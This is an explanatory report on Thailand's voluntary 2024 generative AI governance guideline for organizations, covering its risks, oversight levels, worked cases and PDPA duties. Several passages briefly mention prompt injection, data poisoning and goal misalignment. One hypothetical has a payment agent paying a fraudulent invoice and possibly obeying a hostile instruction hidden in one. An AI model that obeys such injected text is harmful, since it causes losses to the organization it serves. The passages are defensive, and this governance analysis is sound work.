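# Thailand's Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations (2024)

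## What the guideline is, whom it addresses and what force it has

The *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* is a voluntary Thai handbook on how companies and public bodies should adopt generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, code, sound or video in response to a prompt. Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society and the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) issued it on 30 October 2024 through ETDA's AI Governance Center (AIGC), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*. It is 56 pages long and written in Thai, with English chapter titles. The guideline is soft law, meaning official guidance that sets expectations but creates no legal duty or penalty.

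Thailand had no AI statute when the guideline was released, and ETDA put a draft AI Act out for consultation only in July 2026. Organizations were already asking for direction. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior advisor at ETDA, told the Bangkok Post that AIGC had received many inquiries about whether using tools such as ChatGPT was legal and ethical. The newspaper's *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines* reported that at the launch the digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangthong, presented the guideline as a step towards balancing use of the technology with managing its risks. Most of the guideline's likely readers had not yet started using AI. In the 2024 survey figures given in the same report, 17.8% of respondents already used AI, up from 15.2% a year earlier, and 73.3% were considering it, up from 56.6%. The report describes the respondents as people, but the newspaper's later explainer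 attributes the 73.3% to organizations, which fits the subject better.

### ETDA, AIGC and the authors

ETDA is a public agency under the digital ministry. AIGC has been part of it since 2022, at first as the AI Governance Clinic, a name the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still uses in *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025). The center grew out of a national AI strategy for 2022 to 2027. According to Thailand's own entry in an OECD policy database, OECD's *AI Governance Center* (2025), it was founded because of bias, privacy risks and gaps in transparency, and to make Thailand a leader in the field. The entry also reports that AIGC reached more than 20,000 people in 2024 through training and knowledge sharing.

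ETDA's page about AIGC lists four missions for the center: developing a governance framework for AI in electronic transactions, advising organizations, spreading knowledge, and building a network of experts. The list does not include inspection or punishment, so AIGC could write guidance and help people follow it but had no evident way to enforce it.

Six people wrote the guideline. Sak is credited first, followed by Rojana Lamlert, who led the AIGC team, and four specialists. AIGC also has a nine-member international advisory panel and a group of 21 expert fellows from law, medicine, computing and business. Sak is the only one of them credited as an author, so the text looks like in-house work. PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reported that ETDA has since set up an AI Governance Practice Center to continue the work.

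### The five parts

The guideline introduces the technology first, so that managers understand it before deciding what to do with it. Part 1 defines eight terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "large language model", and sorts the output of generative AI into text, source code, images, audio, video, and three-dimensional models or other forms. It names products for most of these types, such as ChatGPT and Claude for text and Midjourney for images.

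Part 2 covers the benefits and limits of generative AI. It presents the benefits as six kinds of task, each with an office example, such as a personnel department drafting interview questions, a sales team researching market trends or an IT department designing a user interface. AIGC then describes eight limits, each with an example. In the example for confabulation (output that looks credible but is false), a user asks for share tips and receives a persuasive recommendation to invest in a company that does not exist. In the example for inconsistency, a company uses a generative system to answer job applicants' questions, and several people applying for the same post receive different descriptions of it.

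Part 3, the longest at 15 pages, covers risk. It takes twelve risks from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds nine measures for managing them, and works through two cases. Part 4 covers ways of deploying the technology and divides organizations into adopters, who use ready-made tools; customizers, who adapt existing models; and makers, who train their own.

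Part 5, on governance, extends the three-part framework of AIGC's 2023 AI Governance Guideline for Executives (the executive guideline). It is only seven pages long and twice refers readers to Part 3 for the risks. In Part 5, AIGC acknowledges that it offers only a broad framework and that each organization must analyse risks and effects in its own setting.

### Generative and "traditional" AI

The whole guideline depends on a distinction AIGC draws in Part 1 between generative AI and what it calls "traditional AI". A generative system takes a person's prompt and produces new content resembling its training data, using probability to select what best fits the prompt. Traditional AI also learns from data, but developers build it to predict, decide or recommend, not to create new content resembling that data. The guideline's examples are systems that forecast sales, diagnose lung disease from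 X-rays or suggest products to shoppers.

The difference lies in what developers build a system to do, not in the underlying technique. AIGC places generative AI within deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered artificial neural networks, but a system for reading X-rays may well use such networks too.

Generative and traditional AI overlap in use. AIGC lists "data analysis and recommendations" among six tasks that benefit from generative AI, and its example is a finance department that uses it to analyse ten years of financial statements for executives. To illustrate a limit, AIGC describes a teacher who uses generative AI to mark essays and cannot explain why a student received a given score. Marking is a decision, so the teacher is using a generative tool for a traditional AI task. It makes sense for an organization in that position to read the guideline as an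 addition to the executive guideline, which covers AI in general. The usual concerns about automated decisions, including bias and unexplainable marks, still apply, and the generative tool adds others, such as different answers to the same input.

The 2024 definition also fits newer AI systems less well. It describes a person who writes a prompt and gets content back. By November 2026, PostToday was describing AI agents that reason, decide and handle tasks automatically. An agent built on a language model still meets the definition because it generates text or code. But its most important output may be an action, such as a payment or a deleted file, which none of AIGC's eight definitions covers.

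### Intended users

AIGC wrote the guideline for executives and relevant staff in organizations, and the text expressly includes both state and private organizations. The Bangkok Post's launch report referred to "executives and enterprises", which leaves out the ministries, state hospitals and public universities that the guideline also covers. The guideline does not define exactly who counts as "relevant staff", but the duties in Part 5 suggest that the term includes at least staff who use generative AI at work, those who supervise its use, and those who build or adapt systems for the organization.

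The guideline does not address companies that develop models for sale. It gives a Thai bank advice on checking an outside supplier's products, but it contains no recommendations for the supplier. It does cover some developers, because a maker in AIGC's sense trains a model from scratch. The example is a Thai fund management company that builds a model specialised in finance and the Thai language to recommend financial products to its customers. The guideline addresses such a firm as an organization pursuing its own business goals.

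The guideline contains no powers, thresholds or procedures for regulators. It is not a guide for consumers either, although Part 2 could give that impression because its examples include a patient asking about stomach pain and other users seeking advice on careers, degrees and the law. These examples illustrate the limits of the technology, and the guideline gives such users no rights and no route of complaint. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot would have to rely on the bank's own procedures or on ordinary law.

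### Legal force

At the end of the guideline's executive summary, AIGC explains that it wrote the text for organizations to adapt as they see fit. Not following it, or adapting only part of it, therefore "does not violate or fail to comply with relevant laws and requirements" (author's translation).

Disregarding the handbook breaks no law, but this does not create a safe harbour, that is, a promise of protection from liability. Whatever the organization does instead remains subject to the statutes that govern it, and in Part 3 AIGC tells organizations to keep checking that their use of generative AI complies with the law.

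Existing law binds organizations whether or not they have read the guideline. Suppose a retailer sets no rules on customer data and takes no precautions with it, and customer records leak after staff paste them into a public chatbot to draft letters. Nobody can penalise the retailer for ignoring AIGC's advice on data governance, but it has breached the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 (PDPA) by failing to protect personal data. According to the Bangkok Post explainer, existing laws, including the data-protection law, intellectual property rights and the Computer Crime Act, support liability in cases such as privacy violations.

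If the retailer had followed every recommendation and the records had still leaked, the clause would not help it. AIGC does not require organizations to follow the guideline, and it offers no immunity to those that do. The retailer might still cite its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable steps, but it is unclear whether a Thai court or regulator would give that any weight.

The same Bangkok Post explainer seems to contradict this, saying that all Thai government agencies would have to follow "these standards" from 2025. The phrase refers loosely to a series of recommendations and guidelines inspired by Unesco's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and the article does not specify which of them would become compulsory. Later evidence suggests that the status of the 2024 guideline did not change. According to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*, ETDA's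 chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, was still speaking in mid-2026 of a "voluntary guideline" that would become mandatory for state agencies "once approved". The 2024 guideline was therefore probably not binding on anyone, including ministries, when it appeared.

### Sources and editions

The guideline's reference list has 16 entries, of which only four come from public or publicly backed bodies: the NIST draft of April 2024, the UK government's generative AI framework, the model governance framework of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and ETDA's own executive guideline. Another six come from consultancies and research firms, including four from McKinsey. The remaining six come from Google Cloud, Microsoft, Databricks and SAP, which sell AI products or the platforms to run them on.

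| Type of source | Entries | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly backed bodies | 4 | NIST, UK government, AI Verify Foundation, ETDA |
| Consultancies and research firms | 6 | McKinsey (4), BCG, Gartner |
| Technology vendors | 6 | Google Cloud (2), Microsoft (2), Databricks, SAP |

The reference list is that of a management handbook. Two of the titles address chief executives, and others explain prompt engineering or how to connect a model to a company's documents. The list includes no academic articles and no statutes, not even the PDPA. The only Thai source is ETDA itself. AIGC says it also drew on international standards, but the list contains no document from an international standards body. The closest is the American draft.

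The mix of sources suits a text meant to help beginners adopt the technology sensibly. Vendors' manuals are a reasonable place to learn how a technique works, but a weaker basis for judging whether an organization needs it, since vendors profit when organizations adopt it. In the body of the text, AIGC names only two of its sources, the NIST draft and the executive guideline, so readers cannot tell which of the claimed benefits come from vendors.

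The circulating file is labeled "Vol1", which could mean a first volume or a first version. No second one is publicly traceable as of December 2026. When the guideline launched, the Bangkok Post called it the "latest version", probably counting the 2023 executive guideline as the earlier one. GovInsider reports that ETDA has also simplified generative AI guidance for schools, in a pilot that trained 100 secondary school teachers, but that is an adaptation for another audience. The 2024 text still gives GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as its examples of foundation models, while advising organizations to update their own rules as the technology changes.

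## The risks it names and the measures it recommends

The *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* lists eight limits in Part 2, which are things generative AI does badly no matter who uses it. The twelve risks in Part 3 are harms that can result from its use, whether careless, malicious or in good faith.

### Eight limits of the technology

Three of the limits concern unreliable answers. A system can confabulate, it can answer the same question differently each time, and its information can be out of date. AIGC gives the example of a user who asks about the law and receives a convincing answer based on legislation no longer in force. It adds in a note that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini could already draw on the internet, so this last limit was shrinking in 2024.

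Three more risks concern context, and AIGC calls them weak judgement, lack of specialist expertise and lack of personal experience. In the first example, a marketing officer asks how to sell a health drink, and the system proposes giving it away in schools because the tactic worked in other industries, although the company's customers include older and working people. In the second, the system advises a patient with stomach pain to take antacids, which could make a pancreatic problem worse. In the third, it advises a user with a talent for art to study engineering. AIGC attributes weak judgement to the way a model builds text from the probability of the next word. In all three examples, however, the system also lacks a fact, and a human adviser who did not ask about the customers, the illness or the talent could have made the same mistake. Organizations can reduce such errors by supplying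 the missing fact.

The remaining two limits concern ethically sensitive subjects and explainability. In the ethics example, a system recommends engineering to men, mentioning the high pay, and nursing to women, telling them it suits them well. AIGC describes neural networks as a "black box" whose inner workings are hard to explain.

Confabulation and bias appear in both lists, but weak explainability and inconsistent output have no entry of their own among the twelve risks. An organization that based its risk register on Part 3 alone could therefore overlook the unexplained essay marks and conflicting job descriptions that AIGC gives as examples in Part 2.

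### Twelve risks of using it

AIGC presents the twelve risks in a single run, in the order of the NIST draft. They are easier to remember in four groups.

The largest group of risks is false or harmful content. Confabulation here includes contradicting an earlier statement in the same context and confusing people, places or historical details. Information integrity concerns people who use AI to create or spread false material, by mistake or on purpose. Dangerous or violent recommendations are outputs that incite or threaten. AI-generated content (AIGC) covers fake images, video and sound that mislead the public about a person or organization. The group also includes obscene or abusive content, which models can produce because their training data came from the open internet. Toxic or biased content is in this group too, and it can spread widely and damage reputations.

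A second group concerns data, property and suppliers:

- **Data privacy:** training data may contain identity-card details, medical histories or addresses, which can leak in an attack or surface in an answer.
- **Information security:** attackers can use generative AI to find weaknesses in an organization's systems. They can also attack the AI itself through prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in its input) or data poisoning (tampering with its training data).
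- **Intellectual property:** output may copy or resemble protected work, or imitate a person's distinctive features without permission.
- **Value chain and component integration:** a model may have learned from third-party material that nobody checked, so nobody can verify its output.

Human-AI configuration is the one risk that arises from how people and systems work together. Staff may distrust sound results, accept bad ones without checking, or use a tool unsafely. The last two risks are that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and that training models uses energy and emits carbon. Both mainly affect society at large.

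AIGC does not say which risks deserve attention first. An accounting firm that uses a ready-made assistant to draft letters can do little about whether the underlying model can produce information about nuclear weapons, which is a matter for the supplier. The firm has far more control over what client data it enters and who checks the letters.

### From NIST's draft to the Thai text

The twelve risks are based on NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risk to generative systems. AIGC worked from the draft, which NIST released on 29 April 2024, even though the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), came out in July, three months before the guideline.

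*NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives the draft's names. Eight of the twelve stayed the same. The other four changed as follows, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| English heading in the guideline | NIST draft, April 2024 | NIST final, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
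| CBRN Weapons | CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Environmental | Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

NIST moved hateful and stereotyping content from the bias category to the one on dangerous content. It also broadened the environmental risk to cover operating models as well as training them. AIGC mentions only training, although most organizations will never train a model and will add to energy use only by running one.

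NIST's draft definition of human-AI configuration included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", meaning roughly that a system pursues something other than what people want from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) recommended giving misalignment its own category, but NIST instead dropped the phrase from its definition. AIGC, which used the draft, kept it as "inconsistency with the goals and/or desired results" (author's translation), so the Thai definition is broader than NIST's final one on this point.

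AIGC's condensed version also omits some of the draft's content. The draft's bias category included weaker performance in languages other than English, and the final version still mentions disparities between languages. AIGC leaves this out, although it may be the part of the category that matters most to a Thai organization choosing a tool. The English heading still includes the word "homogenization", but the Thai text does not explain it.

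The weapons entry contains a plainer omission. Its English heading includes biological weapons, but the Thai heading and explanation refer only to "chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons" (author's translation). NIST's draft definition, quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), mentions biological weapons and "other dangerous biological materials". In its final version, NIST discusses this risk mainly in terms of biological and chemical agents. The Thai omission is more likely a translation error than a deliberate choice, but a hospital laboratory or vaccine maker relying on the Thai wording would miss the part of the risk closest to its own work.

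AIGC borrowed NIST's risks but not the actions that went with them. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, reports that NIST's draft contained tables of actions for managing the risks and marked some as "foundational", the minimum an organization should do. The suggested actions fill 35 pages in the final version, while AIGC offers nine broad, unranked measures in about three pages.

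### Nine measures and no scale

| Measure | What AIGC asks organizations to do |
|---|---|
| Governance structure | Set a framework that fits actual uses, and settle who does what and who answers for the results |
| Legal compliance | Keep checking use against the law, and update internal rules or systems where necessary |
| Ethical culture | Train staff in good practice and check that they follow it |
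| Human oversight | Give people a larger part in the work, so that the organization does not rely too heavily on AI |
| Collaboration between departments | Involve different departments, from assessing risks to planning the response |
| Data governance | Manage data systematically, check its accuracy, protect privacy and understand its context before using it |
| Monitoring and improvement | Evaluate systems before and after launch, and collect users' feedback |
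| External products and services | Assess suppliers' tools, models and datasets, and keep tracking their performance |
| Cybersecurity | Prevent break-ins and leaks, encrypt important data and regularly check access rights |

AIGC presents these as examples and invites organizations to add others. The names vary a little. In the diagram at the end of the bank case, the cybersecurity measure appears as "Evolve Security Protocols", possibly a label from an earlier draft.

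AIGC tells each organization to decide which risks matter most by considering their likelihood and impact, and to review its approach as the technology develops. NIST likewise defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The Thai guideline contains no scoring scale, no threshold for acting or stopping, and no template for recording the result. Neither of its worked cases includes a rating. Part 5 advises reducing risks to an acceptable level but does not explain how to choose that level.

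An employer can follow AIGC's advice using different rating scales and cut-offs, and these choices can change which risks it fixes and in what order. Suppose its chatbot often gives slightly wrong answers about benefits and, on rare occasions, reveals a colleague's appraisal. On a five-point scale, the employer might rate the wrong answers 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the leak 2 and 5. Multiplying these gives 8 for the wrong answers and 10 for the leak, so the leak comes first. On a three-point scale, it might rate the wrong answers 3 and 1 and the leak 1 and 3, which produces a tie at 3. If the employer uses the five-point scale and acts on scores of 10 or more, it will fix only the leak, but with a cut-off of 8 it will fix both.

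The inputs to a risk score are also uncertain. NIST warns that risks are hard to estimate because outsiders can see little of what went into a model's training and the science of measuring AI is immature. AIGC does not repeat this warning, and a beginner could easily trust a neat score too much.

### The HR chatbot

In AIGC's first case, an organization introduces a chatbot to answer employees' questions about benefits, pay and performance results. The chatbot saves the personnel department work, but some employees report false answers and the disclosure of confidential material, such as appraisal reports and personal data. AIGC identifies the risks as confabulation, because the chatbot describes benefits that are not in the organization's documents, and data privacy, because it uses one employee's personal data to answer another's questions.

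It then recommends two of the nine measures. Under monitoring and improvement, the organization adds a button that lets employees mark answers right or wrong, and investigates the causes of wrong answers. The organization then improves the chatbot, for example through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model passages retrieved from chosen documents. Under data governance, the organization sets access and security policies and specifies which data the chatbot may use.

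RAG and the button for reporting errors are reasonable remedies for false answers. With RAG, the chatbot can base its reply about dental cover on the current benefits handbook. The button helps less than it seems to, because employees can only report errors they recognize. An employee who believes the chatbot's description of a nonexistent allowance has no reason to mark the answer wrong.

Neither the feedback button nor RAG prevents the chatbot from disclosing personal information. If the chatbot reveals a colleague's real appraisal score, the answer is accurate, so a button for rating accuracy may record it as a success. Any complaint would come after the disclosure. RAG can make disclosure more likely if the document collection includes appraisal reports, because the search may retrieve a colleague's report that matches the question.

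Only access control deals with the cause. The chatbot has to identify the user, and the system has to filter out documents that user may not see before any text reaches the model. Everyone can then search the benefits handbook, but only the employee concerned and the relevant managers can see an appraisal. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential text is weaker, because the model still receives the text and a prompt injection may extract it. Filtering fails if the organization has fine-tuned the model on personnel files, because the model may then reproduce them without a search. The organization should therefore keep those files out of training.

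AIGC's data-governance measure partly addresses this, but it only calls for policies and does not specify where the check should take place. AIGC's description of the privacy risk does not quite fit the case either, because it concerns personal data used to train a model, whereas a chatbot can just as easily leak records it looks up while answering.

### What the PDPA requires after a leak

AIGC never names the PDPA in the text of the guideline, referring instead to relevant laws in general. It selects the legal-compliance measure for the bank but not for the HR case. A personnel manager would have to look elsewhere for the duties that follow from the leak.

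Under Thailand's *Personal Data Protection Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)*, the employer is the "data controller", since it decides how to use its employees' data. It generally needs consent to disclose personal data, unless the law allowed it to collect the data without consent, for instance because an employment contract made this necessary. Payroll records probably fall under this exception, but that does not entitle a colleague to see them. Section 21 limits use and disclosure to the purpose the employer gave the employee, unless the employee consents to a new purpose or the law allows it. Section 37 requires security measures that prevent unauthorized access and disclosure. The employer must also review those measures when technology changes, and introducing a chatbot seems to be such a change.

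Section 37 also requires the employer to notify the Office of the Personal Data Protection Committee without delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the affected employee and explain the remedy. AIGC does not mention that a report made through the feedback button, such as an employee's report of seeing a colleague's salary, could start the 72-hour period. Such reports therefore need to quickly reach whoever handles data protection.

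The kind of data affects the penalty. Stricter protection covers categories such as health, disability, criminal records and trade-union information, but not salaries or appraisals. The maximum administrative fine for breaching section 21 or 37 is three million baht, rising to five million for unlawfully disclosing data in the stricter categories. Such disclosure can also be a crime if it is likely to harm or humiliate someone. The authorities may first issue a warning or an order to correct the problem. The employee can file a complaint and claim compensation even if the employer acted neither intentionally nor negligently, subject to a few defences. A court may add punitive damages of up to twice the actual compensation.

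A supplier that runs the chatbot on the employer's instructions is a "data processor". It must follow those instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the employer. The employer must have an agreement with the supplier that sets out these duties. The PDPA adds conditions if the data is sent abroad.

Most of the false answers, such as the imaginary dental allowance, do not involve personal data. But if the chatbot tells an employee that she has twelve days of leave when she has four, the employer may have breached its duty under section 35 to keep personal data accurate and not misleading.

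### The bank's credit-card advertising

AIGC's second case concerns a bank whose marketing department uses generative AI to produce credit-card promotions, hoping to work faster, more creatively and with better targeting. The results are often inaccurate or incomplete, and AIGC identifies three risks. The system may confabulate a card benefit, which an officer then passes on to customers without checking. The text may infringe intellectual property by resembling a copyrighted advertisement on the internet. The bank may also publish a promotion that omits conditions or departs from its own policy, which AIGC classes as an information integrity problem.

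The guideline recommends that the bank make marketing officers responsible for checking output before customers see it, and design a process in which people accept or reject each piece of content. The bank should also review copyright and other relevant law, along with the AI provider's policies and terms, and train staff to check facts and report unsuitable output.

This answer suits errors about the product, because the bank knows its own fees and conditions and an officer can compare a draft with the official terms line by line. The bank could reduce the work further by inserting approved text for the interest rate and conditions and having the system write only the rest. AIGC does not suggest this. Three of its four measures depend largely on the same officers noticing mistakes, and their department adopted the tool to work faster.

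Checking is much less effective against infringement. A marketing officer can't know every advertisement on the internet, so a draft that copies one may look original. Searches for similar text and images would help, as would a contract in which the provider accepts some of the liability. AIGC's advice to read the provider's terms at least leads the bank to ask about liability. AIGC does not select collaboration between departments, although the bank's lawyers and product specialists are better placed than its marketers to catch these problems.

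The case also raises a privacy issue that AIGC leaves out. If the bank gives the system customer records to target its advertising more precisely, the PDPA applies to it as it does to the employer. Under section 32, customers may object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the bank must then stop. A reviewer who sees only the finished advertisement cannot tell whether the bank used the data of someone who had objected.

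## How an organization is to deploy, oversee and set rules for generative AI

Part 4 of the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* covers the choice between buying and building a generative AI system. The bank in AIGC's second case could produce its advertisements with an off-the-shelf product, while an HR chatbot that answers from the employer's own documents has to be built, at least in part. Part 5 covers how to govern the resulting system.

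### Adopters, customizers and makers

AIGC sorts organizations into three kinds by how complex their use of generative AI is. An adopter uses ready-made applications, as when a marketing team writes copy with Microsoft 365 Copilot or a design team makes pictures with DALL-E. A customizer adapts a model that someone else has trained. In AIGC's example, a customer-service department uses RAG to build a chatbot on the company's product information and frequently asked questions. A maker trains its own foundation model, the large general model on which applications run, as a fund management company does for its Thai-language finance model.

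Customizers can use RAG, which leaves the model unchanged, or fine-tuning, which trains it further on another dataset. AIGC ranks fine-tuning as the more complex of the two and says it requires a large dataset. Fine-tuning can also make updates harder. If a shop changes its returns policy, a RAG chatbot needs only the new document, but a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old policy until someone retrains it. Makers pre-train models, which means training them from scratch.

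AIGC also divides the technology into four layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, the hardware and network architecture for developing models. The next two are foundation models, such as GPT-4, and development platforms, such as Azure AI Studio and Amazon Bedrock, which supply tools for training, adapting and running models. The fourth is applications, such as the Claude assistant, the layer most staff see. Different kinds of organizations should concentrate on different layers.

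| Kind of user | Technique | Layers to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Using a finished product, with basic prompting | Applications |
| Customizer | RAG or fine-tuning | Foundation models, platforms, applications |
| Maker | Pre-training | Infrastructure, foundation models, platforms |

The maker's row leaves out applications, although the fund company's customers will need one to receive any advice. The adopter's row also covers slightly too little. A marketing team does not need to understand computer chips, but its supplier may replace the underlying model, which may change the team's copy without warning.

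AIGC's ranking measures technical complexity, which is a poor guide to risk. A personnel department that ranks job applicants with an off-the-shelf assistant is an adopter, but it can do far more harm than a maker such as a drinks company that trains its own model to suggest slogans. Adopters could easily conclude from Part 4 that they need little governance, although the ranking may show only that they need less engineering.

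AIGC's brief advice on choosing an approach is that an organization should first decide what it wants to achieve, and that it may use several approaches at once. AIGC warns that makers need money, tools and skilled staff, but it gives no costs and no test for when a simpler approach would do. It also does not explain why the fund company in its example should pre-train a model, when adapting an existing one might produce a good enough Thai financial adviser at a fraction of the cost.

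### Structure, strategy and operation

Part 5 builds on the executive guideline of 2023. According to the OECD, that guideline was meant to be easier to follow than Thailand's 2021 AI ethics guideline, which few organizations had put into practice. ETDA's *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, a set of English slides by the AIGC team, summarises the executive guideline's three parts.

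For the governance structure, the slides propose an AI governance council with at least one senior executive who can set direction and provide resources, plus people from the legal or compliance, technical and business teams. Regulators or outside experts can join if necessary. An organization may also give the job to an existing committee, such as an ethics board, which is probably the only realistic option for a small firm. For generative AI, the 2024 guideline adds that organizations should write policies on its use, assign duties and train people for them. Its two examples of duties are that users check output before using it and report errors to their supervisor. The suggested skills include prompt engineering and improving results with RAG.

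On strategy, the slides advise executives to find where AI can add value, rank possible uses by importance and readiness, plan the data, and draw up a roadmap with a prototype. They also refer to risk standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The 2024 text adds three steps. After choosing a use, the organization picks a form of deployment, from an off-the-shelf product to pre-training a model. It then assesses the risks described in Part 3 and decides how closely people should work with the system.

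Operation covers a system's life from design to retirement and the service it provides. The slides recommend telling people when they are dealing with AI, explaining how to stop it where allowed, and giving them a way to report problems. For generative AI, AIGC adds that organizations should prepare good, current data, build in safeguards against errors, test the system and its output, and use feedback to improve it.

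Most of these operational additions suit customizers and makers. A firm that subscribes to Copilot cannot prepare the model's training data or redesign the model, but it can test answers on its own tasks and collect complaints. AIGC does not connect Part 5 to the three kinds of user in Part 4, so readers must work out which duties apply to them. For an adopter, the most useful parts are the internal policy, the choice of tasks, the duty to check and staff training.

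### How much human oversight

AIGC's rule on human oversight, a single bullet point in Part 5, is that organizations should match the level of collaboration between people and generative AI to the risk and potential harm. The 2024 guideline does not name the levels, but the executive guideline does, and ETDA gives an example of each.

| Level | Role of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People make every decision, and the AI only informs or recommends | AI helps a doctor diagnose a disease |
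| Human-over-the-loop | The AI works or decides by itself, but people can intervene or stop it | A vision system inspects products, and staff can pause it if it makes errors |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI works or decides by itself, and people cannot intervene or stop it | A chatbot, or product recommendations based on customers' behaviour |

The slides list four factors for choosing between them: the level of risk, the severity of the possible harm, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether a person can feasibly intervene. These are more useful than the bullet point in the 2024 handbook, which says that oversight should vary but doesn't list the options. Unfortunately, AIGC did not repeat the four factors there.

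The examples are less reliable than the factors. The slides put chatbots at the level with no human intervention, but AIGC's own HR chatbot disclosed appraisal reports. That harm is serious, and the employer cannot undo it, because a colleague who has read an appraisal will remember it. Intervention is also feasible, because the employer can switch the chatbot off or pass questions about individual staff to a person. By the four factors, this chatbot needs closer oversight than one that gives out opening hours. The fund company's model also needs closer oversight, even though "recommending products" sounds like the harmless example in the table, because a customer can lose far more from a poor suggestion about retirement savings than from one about shoes.

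An organization therefore has to sort its uses by what they do to people and ignore what kind of tool is involved. Siam University's *นโยบายการใช้เทคโนโลยีปัญญาประดิษฐ์ (Artificial Intelligence) อย่างมีจริยธรรมและธรรมาภิบาล* (2026) does this with three tiers:

- **Low risk:** for general documents, summaries and first searches, users check the accuracy or the sources, or state that AI helped, depending on the task.
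- **Medium risk:** when AI analyses students' results or research data, a member of staff or a researcher must verify the output.
- **High risk:** AI may not decide alone on hiring or scholarships, and a committee must review each case. For final grades, the instructor must check the result and take responsibility for it.

Siam University also requires advance approval from its AI committee for high-risk uses. Part 2 of the guideline describes a teacher who marks essays with AI and cannot explain the scores. At Siam University, she would be responsible for each score, so she would have to read the essay closely enough to defend it. The tool would then save her less time than she hoped, but that seems reasonable when the mark counts towards a degree.

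### An agent that does not wait

The duty to check output before use assumes that the output is not used immediately, as when a marketing officer reads a draft and then decides whether to publish it. An undated summary of a staff lecture from the Secretariat of the Prime Minister calls this way of working "AI Draft, Human Craft" and adds that AI's abilities have already gone beyond it. The guideline has no passage on AI agents, which can act on their own output.

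Suppose a company gives an agent access to its invoices and bank account so that it can match each invoice with an order and pay it. One night a fraudster sends a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a different account number, and the agent pays it. The accounts clerk carefully reviews the agent's log the next morning and finds the error eight hours too late. She could not have checked the output before use, because the agent made the payment itself instead of drafting it for approval.

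The company could keep a person in the loop by having the agent prepare each payment and wait for approval. This restores the pause that AIGC's rule depends on, but a clerk who has to approve 300 payments a day will probably stop reading them. The company could instead let the agent make payments while the clerk watches with a stop button. That works on a production line, where staff can pause the machine and discard a few faulty parts, but it is poorly suited to bank transfers because the money may be gone before the clerk notices anything wrong.

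The four factors from the executive guideline still help if the company applies them to each kind of action. Sorting invoices does little harm and is easy to correct, so the agent can do it alone. A small payment to a long-standing account may need only a daily limit and a later check. A first payment to a new account number is risky and hard to reverse, so the clerk should approve it and confirm the number with the supplier by phone. The bank or the payment software has to enforce the limit. Telling the agent to ask first is a weaker safeguard, since the agent may misread that instruction or follow a hostile one hidden in an invoice.

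Part 5 advises organizations to build in mechanisms that prevent errors, which could include limits on an agent's permissions. But AIGC's advice is general, so a manager would have to know already that an agent needs such limits. For agents, the duty to check should therefore become a duty to decide in advance which actions need approval.

### A template for staff rules

AIGC tells organizations to write a policy on generative AI but provides no sample text. *Setting the Ground Rules* (2025), an article by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, explains why many organizations need such a policy. Employees already use these tools at work, often without permission, and the firm considers a ban neither practical nor effective. In its view, a good policy gives staff practical guidance as well as restrictions.

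A Thai template has since filled the gap. *นโยบายการใช้เทคโนโลยี Generative AI ที่ยอมรับได้*, or "Acceptable Use Policy: Generative AI", is marked as an example and has blanks for the organization's name, logo and signatory. Its only reference is the guideline from ETDA's AIGC. The template's origin is unclear because it names no issuer. ETDA may have issued it, but the citation is not evidence of that. The copy on Rajamangala University of Technology Thanyaburi's website is undated, with a blank for the date an organization adopts the policy.

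The template allows seven uses: analysing data and writing reports, programming, drafting documents, getting initial advice on problems, internal communication, publicity material, and any other work a supervisor assigns. The last item means that the list excludes very little. All use must serve the organization's own work. Eight prohibitions follow. Staff may not use generative AI to:

1. replace their own judgement in high-risk decisions, such as legal, medical or financial ones, or those affecting life, property or rights
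2. create false or harmful content
3. use or disclose the organization's confidential information
4. process personal data without the person's consent, or in a way that may break the PDPA or other laws
5. act against good governance or morality, or with a hidden dishonest purpose
6. infringe copyright or other intellectual property
7. promote discrimination, for example by race, religion, sex, age or disability
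8. do anything else that may break a law, rule or order

The first prohibition goes further than anything in the guideline. It would probably stop the company's agent from paying invoices by itself, because a payment is a financial decision that affects property. The fourth prohibition is stricter than the PDPA, which allows some uses of personal data without consent. Read literally, it would stop a personnel office from using even a secure, approved tool on payroll records it lawfully holds under employment contracts. An organization that adopts the template should have a lawyer review the fourth prohibition.

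The template forbids staff to use any internal or classified information with generative AI, but then sets conditions for staff who need to do so. They must use only a tool that the organization has designated, and get approval beforehand in every case from a named person, such as the director. These conditions are presumably an exception to the ban, although the template does not label them as one. A separate ban covers passwords and system settings and has no exception.

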